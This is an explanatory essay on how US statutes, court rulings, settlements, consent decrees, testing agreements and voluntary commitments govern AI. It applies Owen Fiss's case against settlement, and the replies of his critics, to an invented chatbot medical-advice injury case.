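# Private agreements and public rulings as ways of setting rules for AI

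## Agreements, settlements and rulings

In the United States, home to most of the largest AI developers, companies train, test and sell their models under statutes, court rulings, lawsuit settlements, government contracts, testing arrangements and their own public promises. Legislators and judges make their rules in public, but companies, plaintiffs and officials negotiate most of the others, often in private. A term that two parties agree on can govern a product with millions of users. Legal scholars have long disputed whether questions of public importance should be settled this way, and the dispute now extends to AI.

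### The forms a rule can take

A court ruling is a judge's decision in a dispute brought to court. The judge usually explains it in a written opinion, and some opinions govern later cases. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it applies to everyone within its terms, whether or not they have been in a dispute. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that California and New York had passed statutes on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The firm also described a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so another legislature can override a statute, as can the one that passed it.

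Many lawsuits end without a ruling. In a private settlement, the parties end the case by contract before final judgment, usually with a payment, no admission of fault and no decision on the law. If one side later breaks the contract, the other generally has to sue again. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), the parties settled a federal case and then disagreed about the return of some files. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal judge could not order compliance because the disagreement was a contract dispute for the state courts. The judge could have enforced the settlement if the dispute had its own ground for being in federal court, or if the dismissal order had included the settlement's terms or kept jurisdiction over it. Class-action settlements are more public than most because a judge must approve them and the terms go into the court record.

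A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. A party that breaks it risks contempt of court, and a judge can modify it when the law or the facts change. In police reform cases, an independent monitor often reports on progress to the court and the community (City of Minneapolis, *Consent decree explained*). A large recent example is the proposed settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general over Instagram and Facebook (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). It takes effect only if a court enters it as a consent judgment.

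In *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a firefighters' union could present evidence and objections to a consent decree but could not block it by withholding consent, and that the decree placed no duties on the union. An organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city for discrimination, and the two sides agreed on goals for promoting minority firefighters. The union, which had joined the case, objected; its members had voted down an earlier version by 660 to 89. The Court added that a decree may grant broader relief than a judge could have ordered after a trial. Parties can therefore agree to more than the law requires without a court deciding what it requires.

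When a government agency buys an AI system, the contract may also set rules for what officials can do with it. Scholars use the term "regulation by contract" when the terms of individual contracts decide matters of public importance. Some of these deals are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the standard federal procurement rules and let the parties choose how to resolve disputes.

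A testing agreement is a memorandum between an AI developer and a government body that lets the government examine models, often before release. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed such memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and PBS News's *AP sources* (2026) uses a newer name, CAISSI. The memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

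Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, June 2026), added a voluntary review for any "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or create any right that anyone can enforce against the government. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finalized the framework for the review in August, but that the White House had not released it by September 10.

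Voluntary commitments are public promises a company makes about its own conduct, and breaking them carries no penalty in itself. They are a form of soft law, which consists of standards, codes and pledges that guide conduct but are not directly enforceable by governments. *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* (Brookings, 2020) takes this definition of soft law from the law professor Gary Marchant. A promise can still have legal consequences, because a state that thinks a company has misled the public can sue for deception, as Arizona did in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*).

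The weakness of a voluntary commitment is that it is easy to change. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, restricted minors' access to some features and later entered bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general then warned that the restrictions were not compulsory and that a buyer could reverse them, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). By late November, a coalition of 42 opposed the company's plan to auction the platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

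The table gives the usual position for each form. Individual agreements can depart from it.

| Form | Whom it binds | Public text? | Published reasons? | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | The parties; an appellate ruling also binds lower courts in its jurisdiction | Usually | Usually, in an opinion | The winning party, through the court | Reversal on appeal, later overruling, or a new statute |
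| Statute | Everyone within its terms | Yes | Not required, though debates are public | Agencies or prosecutors; private plaintiffs if the law lets them sue | Amendment, repeal, a court striking it down, or an overriding federal law |
| Consent decree | Only parties that agreed | Usually, in the court record | For the judge's approval, but seldom on who was right | The parties, through contempt of court | Modification by the court |
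| Private settlement | Only the signers | Often confidential | No | A signer, by suing for breach | A new agreement between the signers |
| Government contract | The agency and the contractor | Sometimes, in part | Rarely | The two parties | Amendment; under many standard contracts the agency can also order some changes |
| Testing agreement | The developer and the agency, so far as the terms are binding at all | Often only an announcement | Rarely | At most the two parties | Renegotiation or withdrawal |
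| Voluntary commitment | No one, as a matter of law | Yes | Sometimes | No one directly; a state may sue over deception | The company, or a new owner, revises or drops it |

### When a ruling is precedent

A precedent is a court decision that later courts either must follow (binding precedent) or may take guidance from (persuasive precedent). Which kind it is depends on where the court sits in the hierarchy. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold trials, with 12 regional courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top. A court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025, *Which Court Is Binding?*). A ruling by the court of appeals for one region therefore binds the trial courts in that region, but judges elsewhere follow it only as far as its reasoning convinces them.

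A trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. It does not bind even the same judge in a later case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Alexi quotes the passage in *Is a federal district court judge's decision not binding precedent*. Lawyers still cite such opinions, and a careful one may carry a good deal of weight in a field as new as AI, with few appellate decisions.

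Wayne and colleagues point out that a federal appeals court's rulings do not bind the state courts in its region. This matters for injuries that chatbots cause, because claims of negligence and defective design rest mostly on state law. A developer could win on a point in a federal court in California and lose on the same point in a California state court.

A settlement is neither binding nor persuasive in later cases, because no judge has decided anything and there is no reasoning to weigh. But a settlement does not normally erase a ruling that a judge has already issued. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). A lender had lost a bankruptcy dispute with the owner of an Idaho shopping mall in the court of appeals, persuaded the Supreme Court to hear the case, and then settled. It asked the justices to vacate, or cancel,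 the lower ruling. They refused unanimously. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the lender had chosen to give up its appeal and so had no fair claim to escape the result. Quoting an earlier dissent, he added that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants".

Before the Supreme Court decided *US Bancorp Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership*, federal courts routinely vacated rulings when the parties settled on appeal, according to the advocacy group Public Justice. Wealthy litigants with many similar cases could in effect pay to have a damaging ruling erased. Lawyers call such litigants repeat players, because they care about the rule a case sets as well as its outcome. The justices still allowed vacatur in "exceptional circumstances", though aettlement clause requesting it does not count as one. Commentary on JD Supra, a site for legal analysis, describes an Eleventh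 Circuit panel that found such circumstances and vacated a ruling. Usually, though, a company that wants to settle without leaving an adverse opinion for later plaintiffs to cite must do so before the court rules.

### One dispute by three routes

Suppose that a woman with a heart condition asks a chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy with her prescription. The chatbot tells her, wrongly, that she can, and she spends a week in hospital. She sues the developer. (The case is invented.)

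If a user sues over bad medical advice from a chatbot, the developer might pay her in return for confidentiality. The next injured user can then find her complaint in the court file, followed by a short notice of dismissal. He cannot learn what she received, whether the developer's engineers had seen the fault before, or whether a judge would have thought she had a case. He would not find even the complaint if she had settled before filing. A rival company's lawyers can guess that such claims cost something and may add a warning out of caution, but they do not know what warning would be enough. A legislator who wants to know whether existing law covers such advice has only untested allegations to work from.

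Now suppose she refuses the money. The trial judge dismisses her case, ruling that a developer owes users no duty of care over a chatbot's answers, and she appeals. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reverses in a published opinion, holding that a developer does owe reasonable care when its chatbot gives medical advice. Federal trial courts in the region must follow that opinion. Later Ninth Circuit panels must follow it too, according to a Pepperdine University guide to precedent, until a larger "en banc" group of the court's judges overrules it. The next injured user knows that his claim can go forward in those courts and roughly what he must prove. The rival company took no part in the case, but its lawyers know that judges will hold it to the same duty, and they can study the opinion for ways their product differs. The legislator can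 also read the opinion and, if the judges seem to have got it wrong, draft a statute to replace their rule.

Even so, the opinion establishes only that such a claim is possible. It does not decide whether this developer was careless, and the internal test results that bear on that question may never become public if the parties settle a week later. If she had lost the appeal, the precedent would have barred the next user from bringing such a claim in the region's federal courts.

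A private agreement with a regulator distributes knowledge differently. Suppose a state agency hears of the injury and opens an inquiry. The developer agrees to check every answer about drug combinations against a vetted database and to send the agency its error rates each quarter. In return, the agency agrees to close the inquiry and keep the reports confidential. Its staff may now know more about the fault than a judge would have learned, and the checks may protect the next user from harm, which neither the payment nor the appellate opinion guarantees. If a bad answer still reaches him, he has no ruling to cite and no practical way to rely on a promise he has never seen. The rival has no duty to build the same safeguard and may not know that it exists. A legislator can question the agency at a hearing, but the agreement's confidentiality terms and the state's public records law determine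 whether she can read it.

### Accountability and public reasoning

The invented case involves two different things that people want from a rule-maker. One is accountability, which concerns who can demand an answer and with what sanction. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences need only be possible, and Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanction" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress.

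Bovens stressed that transparency alone fails this test because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A company can post a safety report on its website without having to answer to anyone about it. Consultation also fails, because it informs future decisions, while accountability in his sense concerns past conduct. Bovens was writing about European public institutions. When his idea is applied to AI companies, a regulator that questions a developer is the developer's forum, but it must also explain its own conduct to legislators and voters. If the agreement between them is secret, the developer may be answering for its conduct while the regulator answers to hardly anyone for the agreement.

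Public reasoning means publishing the grounds for a decision so that outsiders can examine and contest them. Public reasoning and accountability often do not occur together. The secret deal over drug advice provides some accountability but almost no public reasoning. A company's published safety policy may explain its reasoning over several pages but provide almost no accountability. Legislators answer to voters for a statute but need not state their reasons in it. An appellate opinion provides both, but only on questions that litigants bring and do not settle before the ruling.

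People who value both standards still disagree about what those standards require. Supporters of public rulings, including the legal scholar Owen Fiss in his objections to settlement, argue that public bodies must decide questions of public importance and publish their reasons. Defenders of settlements and voluntary rules argue that agreements work as well or better, because the people who write them know the technology and can revise the terms quickly. Others accept private agreements if public law sets their terms, such as what the parties must disclose and who may challenge the result.

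## The case for public rulings

In the early 1980s, a movement in American law promoted negotiation and mediation as alternatives to trial. Derek Bok, the president of Harvard, urged law schools to teach "the gentler arts of reconciliation and accommodation", and a 1983 change to the federal rules of procedure made settlement an explicit purpose of pretrial conferences. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, replied in *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984), which scholars still argue over. He argued that settlement, like plea bargaining, reduces the courts' caseloads but often does so by pressing someone into a deal, and that the result may be unjust. He thought the movement pictured a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbors who ask a stranger to break the deadlock. If that picture is right, a settlement does everything a judgment would do, at lower cost.

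### Four arguments against settlement

The neighbors in the picture are about equally strong, so their settlement should roughly match what each expects a court to order. Fiss had other litigants in mind, such as an injured worker suing a large corporation. The worker may lack the information to predict how a trial would go. He may need money at once and accept less than his claim is worth. He may also be unable to pay for the case, and the company can raise his costs through procedural demands. He bears these costs even if he settles, because the company can subtract them from its offer. Suppose that a trial would probably bring him $100,000 and cost him $40,000. The company can offer $60,000, knowing that this leaves him no worse off than a trial would.

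Fiss thought that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings did not close this gap, since they take only certain kinds of cases and the client depends on their willingness to invest in his. He conceded that wealth distorts judgments as well as settlements, but a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and bring in outsiders. In a suit over conditions in Texas prisons, for example, the judge ordered the federal government to take part and investigate the prisoners' allegations. Fiss expected such measures to make only a small difference. He relied more on the principle that a court is supposed to struggle against unequal wealth, while bargaining treats it as a legitimate part of the process.

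He next argued that a settlement gets its authority from the parties' consent, but many parties are organizations or groups, and it is often unclear who may consent for them. A chief executive may settle to hide embarrassing facts that shareholders would want to know. Government lawyers may try to bind successors who disagree with them. The Justice Department, for example, negotiated a consent decree on discrimination in Birmingham, Alabama, then announced in 1984 that it would support white employees who were attacking the resulting policy. Groups such as prison inmates or the buyers of a kitchen appliance have no procedure for giving consent, and the person who represents them in a class action is usually self-appointed.

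A judge who reviews a class settlement cannot find out whether hundreds of thousands of people consent. According to Fiss, the judge instead asks how close the settlement comes to the judgment a trial would have produced. But no trial has taken place, and the two sides, who would normally expose the weaknesses in each other's case, both want the judge to approve the settlement.

Fiss also doubted that a court could supervise a bargain well in later years. Some orders stay in force for decades, and a judge who entered the parties' agreement without trying the case does not know what danger the order was meant to remove. One consent decree governed the meatpacking industry from 1920, and a judge asked to change it in 1960 had to reconstruct the conditions of forty years earlier. Fiss also thought that judges were reluctant to punish people, especially senior officials, for breaking terms that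 rested only on consent. In a case about Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities, a federal appeals court would not hold the governor in contempt after the legislature refused to fund the committee overseeing the decree.

The last argument concerns the purpose of courts. Judges are public officials, and Fiss thought their job was to interpret the values in the Constitution and in statutes and to "bring reality into accord with them". They cannot seek out cases, so a settlement takes away a chance to do this. The two sides in a school segregation case, for example, might agree on terms that keep the peace but leave the schools unequal. Fiss argued that society gets less from a settlement than it appears to get and does not know what it gives up in return, though he did not propose forcing anyone to litigate.

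### Where the idea came from

Twenty-five years later, in *The History of an Idea*, Fiss (2009) called the arguments about power, consent and supervision "labored". He now thought the argument about the purpose of courts mattered most, and traced it to his years as a government civil rights lawyer, from 1966 to 1968. About 2,000 southern school districts were then openly defying the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. In Montgomery, Judge Frank M. Johnson Jr. had in effect taken charge of desegregation in most of Alabama's districts. His neighbors shunned him, and he was very reluctant to jail or fine local officials. To get people to comply with orders that almost all of them disliked, he heard everyone affected, tried the facts and the law in open court, and publicly justified his decisions on principle.

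Fiss calls these duties "the strictures of public reason", which also require judges to confront grievances they would prefer to avoid. Judges must listen before they publish their reasons. Fiss does not credit them with special moral expertise, and he accepts that they make mistakes. But he claims that over many cases, a judge who keeps to these duties will come closer to justice than two parties pursuing their own interests, who might reach a just bargain only by luck. He offers no measurements to support this, and his evidence is largely the work of one admired judge in a struggle where one side was plainly defying the Constitution.

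Fiss reached a stricter conclusion after a second experience, representing the government in a race discrimination suit against an electricians' union in Cleveland. Judge Ben C. Green pressed both sides to settle and told them how he was likely to rule. Fiss refused, the judge ruled as he had warned, and an appeals court reversed the ruling. Fiss concluded that judges should neither promote nor approve settlements, even consent decrees or class settlements. Taken literally, this would abolish the kinds of settlement that outsiders can most easily read and challenge. In *Foreword*, which introduced a symposium on the essay, Erichson (2009) noted that Fiss had backed away from his objections to the bargaining process but not from his preference for justice over peace.

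The change of emphasis affects which disputes the theory covers. Unequal resources and doubtful consent depend on who the parties are, and Moffitt pointed out in *Three Things To Be Against* (2009) that both problems also occur in litigation. The argument about public values applies even to two rich companies with excellent lawyers, as long as their dispute raises a question the public needs answered.

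### The public realm and the supply of precedent

The philosopher David Luban took up that argument in *Settlements and the Erosion of the Public Realm* (1995). He held that lawsuits are one of the places where a democracy argues about its values. Judges review facts in public and state the rules that follow, and their rulings open some political debates and close others. *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995), a reply by the law professor and mediator Menkel-Meadow, reports that Luban made large concessions. He accepted that a modern society cannot do without settlement, and he thought that too many cases would produce inconsistent precedents. He objected mainly to secret settlements, which hide both their terms and what the parties learned from each other's documents and witnesses.

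*Rethinking Settlement* (Bilsky and Fisher, 2014) organizes the debate around Luban's distinction between the practical benefits of public judgment and its value in itself. Someone who doubts that trials are a form of democratic deliberation can still want the practical benefits. Rulings guide people who were never in court, and findings of fact can warn the public about a dangerous defendant. Open judgment also makes it harder for two parties to solve their problem at someone else's expense. Bilsky and Fisher give the example of a pollution settlement that diverts the waste to people who had no part in the negotiations.

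Economists describe the guidance that rulings provide as a public good. One person can use a precedent without leaving less for others, and nobody can restrict it to those who paid for the case. Each litigant therefore has a reason to settle and rely on rules that other people's lawsuits produce. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, observed that a person whose case becomes a landmark receives no royalty when later courts use it. They thought settlements add little to the supply of precedent even when the terms are public, because a sum of money reveals little about the content of a legal rule. Trials that decide only disputed facts also add little law.

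Landes and Posner treated precedents as a form of capital, which courts build up and which loses value as conditions change. If L(t) is the stock in year t, I the precedents that courts add in a year, and d the share of the stock's value that is lost in a year, then

L(t) = I(t−1) + (1 − d) × L(t−1).

If d, the share of precedents that goes out of date each year, is one tenth, courts must add a tenth of the stock every year to keep it level. If each precedent costs the same to produce, society should keep adding to the stock until the yearly value of one more precedent equals its cost multiplied by (r + d), where r is the discount rate. The right stock is larger when more people use the rules and smaller when the rules go out of date quickly.

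AI products have a great many users, which makes a clear rule valuable, but they change within months, which can make a ruling obsolete. Landes and Posner expected a broad principle of liability to outlast a holding that railroads must post flagmen at certain crossings. By the same reasoning, a ruling about one model's content filter could soon be useless, while a ruling on whether developers owe users reasonable care might last for decades. Their sample of 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975 gives some idea of how long rulings stay useful. Citations to appeals courts and other courts below the Supreme Court were about 16 years old on average in tort and contract cases, but only 4 in civil rights cases. Part of that gap reflects the number of new civil rights rulings available to cite, rather than how quickly older ones became obsolete.

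The same model also gives a reason not to be alarmed by a shortage of rules, which tends to correct itself. When a new statute or technology leaves the law unclear, the two sides of a dispute are more likely to disagree about who would win. This makes it harder to settle, so more disputes go to court and produce new precedents as a by-product. Landes and Posner still thought that private arbitration could draw disputes away from the courts and that a public subsidy for litigation might be justified. More law is not always an improvement, either, and in *Adjudication as a Private Good* they were disappointed to find that public courts do not automatically produce efficient rules.

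### A recent application to corporations

Fiss built his theory on suits against public bodies, such as school desegregation cases. Ahmad (2023), in *Against Settlement in Transnational Business and Human Rights Litigation*, applied it to suits against private companies accused of abuses abroad, where the law is new and the parties are very unequal. These cases are closer to AI litigation than school desegregation cases are.

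In the first of Ahmad's three cases, refugees from Eritrea sued Nevsun Resources, a Canadian mining company, in 2014. They alleged that they had been forced to work at a mine the company partly owned while they were conscripts in the Eritrean military. Canada's Supreme Court let the case proceed in early 2020, and the parties settled that October on terms that Canadian Lawyer's *Nevsun settles with Eritrean plaintiffs* describes as confidential. Amnesty International applauded the outcome. But Dalhousie University's *Should Canadian Companies Be Held Civilly Liable in Canada* pointed out that no court had decided whether a company based in Canada can be liable for breaches of international law abroad, so that question remained open for the next claimants.

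The second example concerns deaths and injuries at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. Villagers sued in Britain and settled in 2015, and new claimants sued there in 2020. Ahmad concludes that settlement failed to stop the harm. The new claims give him some support, but they don't show that a judgment would have done better, since no court issued one. His third example, a suit against Tahoe Resources, ended in a settlement, and the company's side publicly acknowledged wrongdoing. Ahmad still counts it as an escape from accountability. His view fits Fiss's theory, in which an apology is no substitute for a court's interpretation of the law, but it fits less well with Bovens's definition of accountability, which doesn't require the forum to be a court.

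### Applying the arguments to AI

Fiss's argument about unequal resources holds for many lawsuits against AI companies. In the invented case of the woman whom a chatbot misled about a cold remedy, the developer can afford years of litigation and she probably cannot. The gap in information may be wider than in Fiss's examples, because the developer holds the test results and the records of how the system was built. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings would need expert help to estimate the woman's chances. The argument is much weaker when the developer's opponent is a large publisher or a coalition of state attorneys general, like the 51 who negotiated with Meta.

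An AI laboratory and a government each have power over the other. The government can legislate, prosecute and withhold contracts. The laboratory understands its models better than anyone else and can refuse access when testing is voluntary. Either side might get the other to accept poor terms. But this would not happen in the way Fiss described, because neither side is an injured person who needs money, and there is no expected court judgment that the agreement could fall short of.

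An adult who settles her own injury claim can consent for herself. She cannot consent for later users, but the settlement does not bind them. The objection about authority to consent applies fully to class actions, because a few plaintiffs and their lawyers bargain away the claims of people they have never met. Court approval and a right to opt out reduce the problem, though Fiss would reply that the judge is then comparing the deal with a verdict that was never reached.

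Consent is also a problem for testing agreements. A few officials decide how much testing is enough on behalf of everyone a dangerous model might harm, including people in other countries who have no vote. Unlike a self-appointed class representative, however, these officials work for an elected government. The Birmingham decree was supposed to bind later officials, but a new administration can renegotiate or abandon a voluntary testing agreement. That makes the agreement less objectionable on Fiss's grounds but also less reliable as protection.

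**Later supervision.** Most private settlements leave the court with nothing to supervise. If the chatbot's developer had promised the injured woman a better safeguard, a judge asked to enforce the promise three years later might face a different model and have no findings about the original fault. A consent decree keeps the court involved, but the judge still lacks those findings, a weakness Fiss identified in the meatpacking case. AI products also change faster than the meatpacking industry did. Detailed reporting duties or an expert monitor could give the judge some of the missing information.

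The objection mostly fails for testing agreements. A government laboratory that has examined several generations of a model may understand the danger better than a judge would after a trial. But if the developer stops cooperating, the laboratory may have no order to enforce and no court to go to.

The public-values argument applies to AI lawsuits with little change when the law is unsettled. Far more people than the parties have a stake in whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted books without permission, or owes a duty of care to someone who relies on a chatbot. If the dispute is only about whether a particular conversation caused an injury, a judgment would add little law. Luban's concern about lost facts would still apply, since the evidence might reveal a fault that affects other users.

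A testing agreement can settle questions of public value, such as how much risk is acceptable before release, without anyone publishing the answer. It does not, however, deprive a court of a chance to interpret the law, because nobody has brought a case.

### Where the comparison with settlement breaks down

Unlike a settlement, a testing agreement does not replace a judgment that a court could have given, because there is no dispute or claimant. If Anthropic and OpenAI had not signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, the companies might have tested their models privately, or Congress might eventually have made testing compulsory. The agreements should therefore be compared with regulation. A federal agency that makes a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments, give its reasons and defend the rule in court if someone with standing challenges it. A memorandum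 can skip these steps, and the White House has gone further by not publishing its framework for reviewing covered frontier models. But no federal rule requires this testing, and a critic must show that such a rule was a realistic alternative before blaming the agreements for its absence.

Fiss's own theory of legitimacy also limits how far his argument applies outside the courts. Fiss argued that the public consents to a system of government as a whole, and that each institution's legitimacy within it depends on performing its particular function well. Judges must hear all affected parties and give principled reasons because that is how courts perform their function. It does not follow that a testing agency must behave like a court. The agency may have good reason to keep a model's weaknesses secret or to talk informally with engineers. The claim that it should publish the grounds for its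 decisions needs a further argument, from administrative law or democratic accountability.

Some agreements with governments are much closer to settlements. If a state attorney general investigates a chatbot company for deception and drops the inquiry in return for promises, the state has given up a claim that a court could have decided. Fiss's worry about government lawyers who bargain away public claims applies directly to such a deal. It is useful to distinguish agreements by whether someone has a legal claim to give up, which may not be clear from what the document is called.

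### Whether the argument is too broad

Issacharoff and Klonoff (2009), in *The Public Value of Settlement*, object that Fiss generalizes from extraordinary cases. When two motorists have a minor collision, for example, nobody wants them to spend years in court. Defenders of settlement make the same point about many kinds of ordinary disputes.

Fiss had anticipated this, and believed that cases with unequal parties, doubtful consent, a need for long supervision or an important legal question probably dominated the docket. He added that counting cases is misleading, because the long-running suit over segregation in Los Angeles schools affected far more people than a suit over a car accident. He also rejected a "two-track" system that would send routine cases to settlement and important ones to trial. The features that make settlement troubling, such as the parties' wealth or the need to interpret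 the law, do not correspond to subject matter, so nobody could reliably sort the cases in advance.

Although Menkel-Meadow defends settlement in many cases, she gave him some support. She had just spent two months mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles, and many of these small disputes involved insurers' suspicions of widespread fraud or lawyers' arguments about how the racial makeup of a jury would affect an award. But if every collision may contain a public question, the theory gives little help in choosing which cases courts should decide, and they cannot try them all. Lederman (2000), in *Precedent Lost*, estimated that about 90 percent of cases filed in court settle.

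The claim is easier to defend if it covers only new legal questions with wide effects, and Ahmad limits his own argument to novel or contentious disputes. The narrower claim does not depend on poverty, coercion or faulty consent. When the parties settle such a case, everyone else goes without an answer to the legal question, and the parties have no reason to consider that loss. A single settlement may only postpone the answer until the next suit. The loss becomes serious if defendants can keep settling before any court rules, because the self-correction that Landes and Posner described would fail.

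This narrower claim gives judges a reason not to press for settlement in such cases, and governments a reason to help pay for litigation whose benefits are widely shared. But it doesn't oblige the injured user to refuse money she needs so that strangers can have a precedent. A legislature could also answer the question, perhaps sooner and after hearing from more people. And a lawsuit would often give the public a binding answer only if the losing side appealed and the parties didn't settle before the appeals court ruled.

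## The case for settlements and voluntary rules

Fiss wrote mainly about what the public loses when a case settles. His critics focus on the people who brought the case, and many think a trial would have served those people worse than a settlement. Some also think his picture of weak plaintiffs and strong defendants is out of date.

### What injured people gain

In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff answer Fiss's point about unequal resources by citing a change in the market for lawyers. After 1984, some plaintiffs' firms grew rich enough to pay for years of litigation, and began to collect similar claims and share the work. A firm with thousands of claims against one company is a repeat player, like the company. Tobacco companies had faced hundreds of injury suits since the 1950s and could claim that they had never paid a penny. In 1997 and 1998 they settled with the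 states for more than $240 billion. By then some judges worried instead that companies were settling weak class actions because a single jury could bankrupt them.

Issacharoff and Klonoff acknowledge that they worked on some of the cases they discuss, and they first met on opposite sides of tobacco litigation. Their examples, which are among the largest settlements of the period, show that powerful plaintiffs' firms exist, but not that a typical injured person can hire one. The woman in the invented chatbot case would probably interest such a firm only if many other users had similar claims.

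The argument for settlements is most persuasive for mass claims. About 50,000 people claimed that the painkiller Vioxx had given them heart attacks or strokes. Its maker, Merck, won twelve of the early trials and lost five, and two ended in mistrials. Merck appealed its losses without paying anything. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the claims. An administrator would review each claimant's medical records, so that people with similar injuries did not depend on different juries.

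Trials had gone badly for plaintiffs partly because of the rules of proof. Vioxx raised the rate of heart attacks among its users, but each plaintiff had to show that the drug had more likely than not caused hers. In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 users would have had a heart attack anyway, and a drug raises the number to 150. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, there is a one-in-three chance that the drug caused any given patient's heart attack. A court that applies the rule strictly must reject all 150 claims, although the drug caused 50 of the heart attacks. A settlement can pay every claimant a third of her losses, so that the company pays for about as much harm as it caused. An AI product that slightly raised the risk of some injury among millions of users would create the same problem of proof.

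Menkel-Meadow argues more generally, following the legal scholar John Coons, that when the facts are in real doubt or two legal principles conflict, dividing the loss may be more accurate than declaring one side the winner. Fiss had warned that parties might settle and leave justice undone. His critics argue that paying many injured people promptly and consistently is a large part of justice, and that it also deters companies from causing harm. But Issacharoff and Klonoff accept that in some civil rights cases nothing can replace a formal judgment.

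### Consent, and terms that a court could not order

Issacharoff and Klonoff think that Fiss's argument about consent was stronger. When a lawyer settles for a group of clients outside a class action, professional rules require each client's informed, written agreement. Members of a class seeking damages receive notice and can leave the class, object to a settlement or appeal a judge's approval of it. These protections often work poorly. In some "coupon" settlements, for example, the lawyers collected large fees while class members got discounts of little value.

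But a trial would not give class members more of a voice. In a Florida tobacco case with an estimated 700,000 class members, those who were not named representatives played little or no part in the trial. A judge must consider whether a class settlement is fair to its members, but no similar rule covers the choices their lawyers make at trial.

Menkel-Meadow thinks that whether people should be free to settle a dispute depends on who owns it. If it belongs to the people in it, their consent is a good reason to let them end it, and they have no duty to give the public a precedent. They may also want privacy. Someone who sues over sexual harassment may be as anxious as the defendant to keep the details out of the newspapers. If courts made every settlement public, more people would take their disputes to private judges, and the public would learn even less.

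Menkel-Meadow sets conditions on this defense. As a mediator, she saw many people settle out of frustration, and she doubts that consent is real when someone cannot afford to wait for a trial. She also leaves open Luban's objection that two parties can settle in ways that harm people outside the case, such as later users of a faulty chatbot.

As in the Cleveland firefighters' case, parties can also agree to more than a judge could order. Courts mostly award money, but a settlement can include an apology, a new contract or a change in how the two sides will deal with each other. *Three Things To Be Against*, by Moffitt, describes how the US Postal Service accused an electro-pop band called The Postal Service of infringing its trademark. Under the settlement, the band kept its name and agreed to promote the mail to its fans and play at an annual postal event. Moffitt notes that disputes over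 intellectual property often end in licenses, which give both sides something that a ruling on infringement would not.

In 2000, Coca-Cola's settlement with 2,200 current and former Black employees went much further. It included $192.5 million and created a seven-member task force to oversee the company's employment practices for four years. The company had to follow the task force's recommendations unless it persuaded the court otherwise. The judge who approved the settlement thought these terms probably exceeded what the court could have ordered after a trial. Coca-Cola later asked for a fifth year of oversight.

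Issacharoff and Klonoff use this case against Fiss's claim that courts cannot supervise a bargain well. They rely on a favorable assessment by the law professor Nancy Levit. They also cite a less encouraging study by Michael Selmi, who concluded that class actions over job discrimination mostly transfer money and change a company only when it sees change as in its interest.

The tobacco settlement shows how much such terms can achieve and how they can harm outsiders. Cigarette makers agreed with 46 states to stop using cartoons in advertisements, give up most outdoor advertising and limit their sponsorship of events. A court that imposed these limits would have faced serious objections under the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech, but the states could enforce them as a contract. A chatbot company could likewise agree to restrictions on its product's output that a court might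 hesitate to order. But the legal scholar Richard Nagareda suggested that the tobacco deal amounted to a cartel under state protection, and most of the money was to come from future smokers. The companies and the states had accepted the terms, but new competitors and future customers had no say in them.

### Why settlement needs some trials

Moffitt thinks that people should oppose imbalances of power, lawyers who act against their clients' interests, and barriers that keep people out of court, rather than settlement itself. He argues that all three problems also occur in litigation, so it is unfair to compare an ideal trial with a real settlement, or an ideal mediation with a real lawsuit.

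He also argues that settlement and litigation have come to depend on each other. Settlements free judges to spend time on the cases that need them. Courts, in turn, enforce settlements and clarify the law, so that the parties have some idea of what a claim is worth. But courts often have not clarified the law that applies to disputes over AI. If no court has decided what care a chatbot's developer owes its users, both sides must guess at the value of an injured user's claim. Moffitt's defense of settlement therefore also supports having some rulings.

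Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, reached a similar position from experience. He saw clearing cases to make way for the next ones as part of a judge's job. *Comments on Owen M. Fiss, Against Settlement (1984)* (Weinstein, 2009) describes more than 30,000 cases over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa that other federal courts had sent to his court. Almost all of them settled. All the federal courts held fewer than 2,500 civil jury trials a year.

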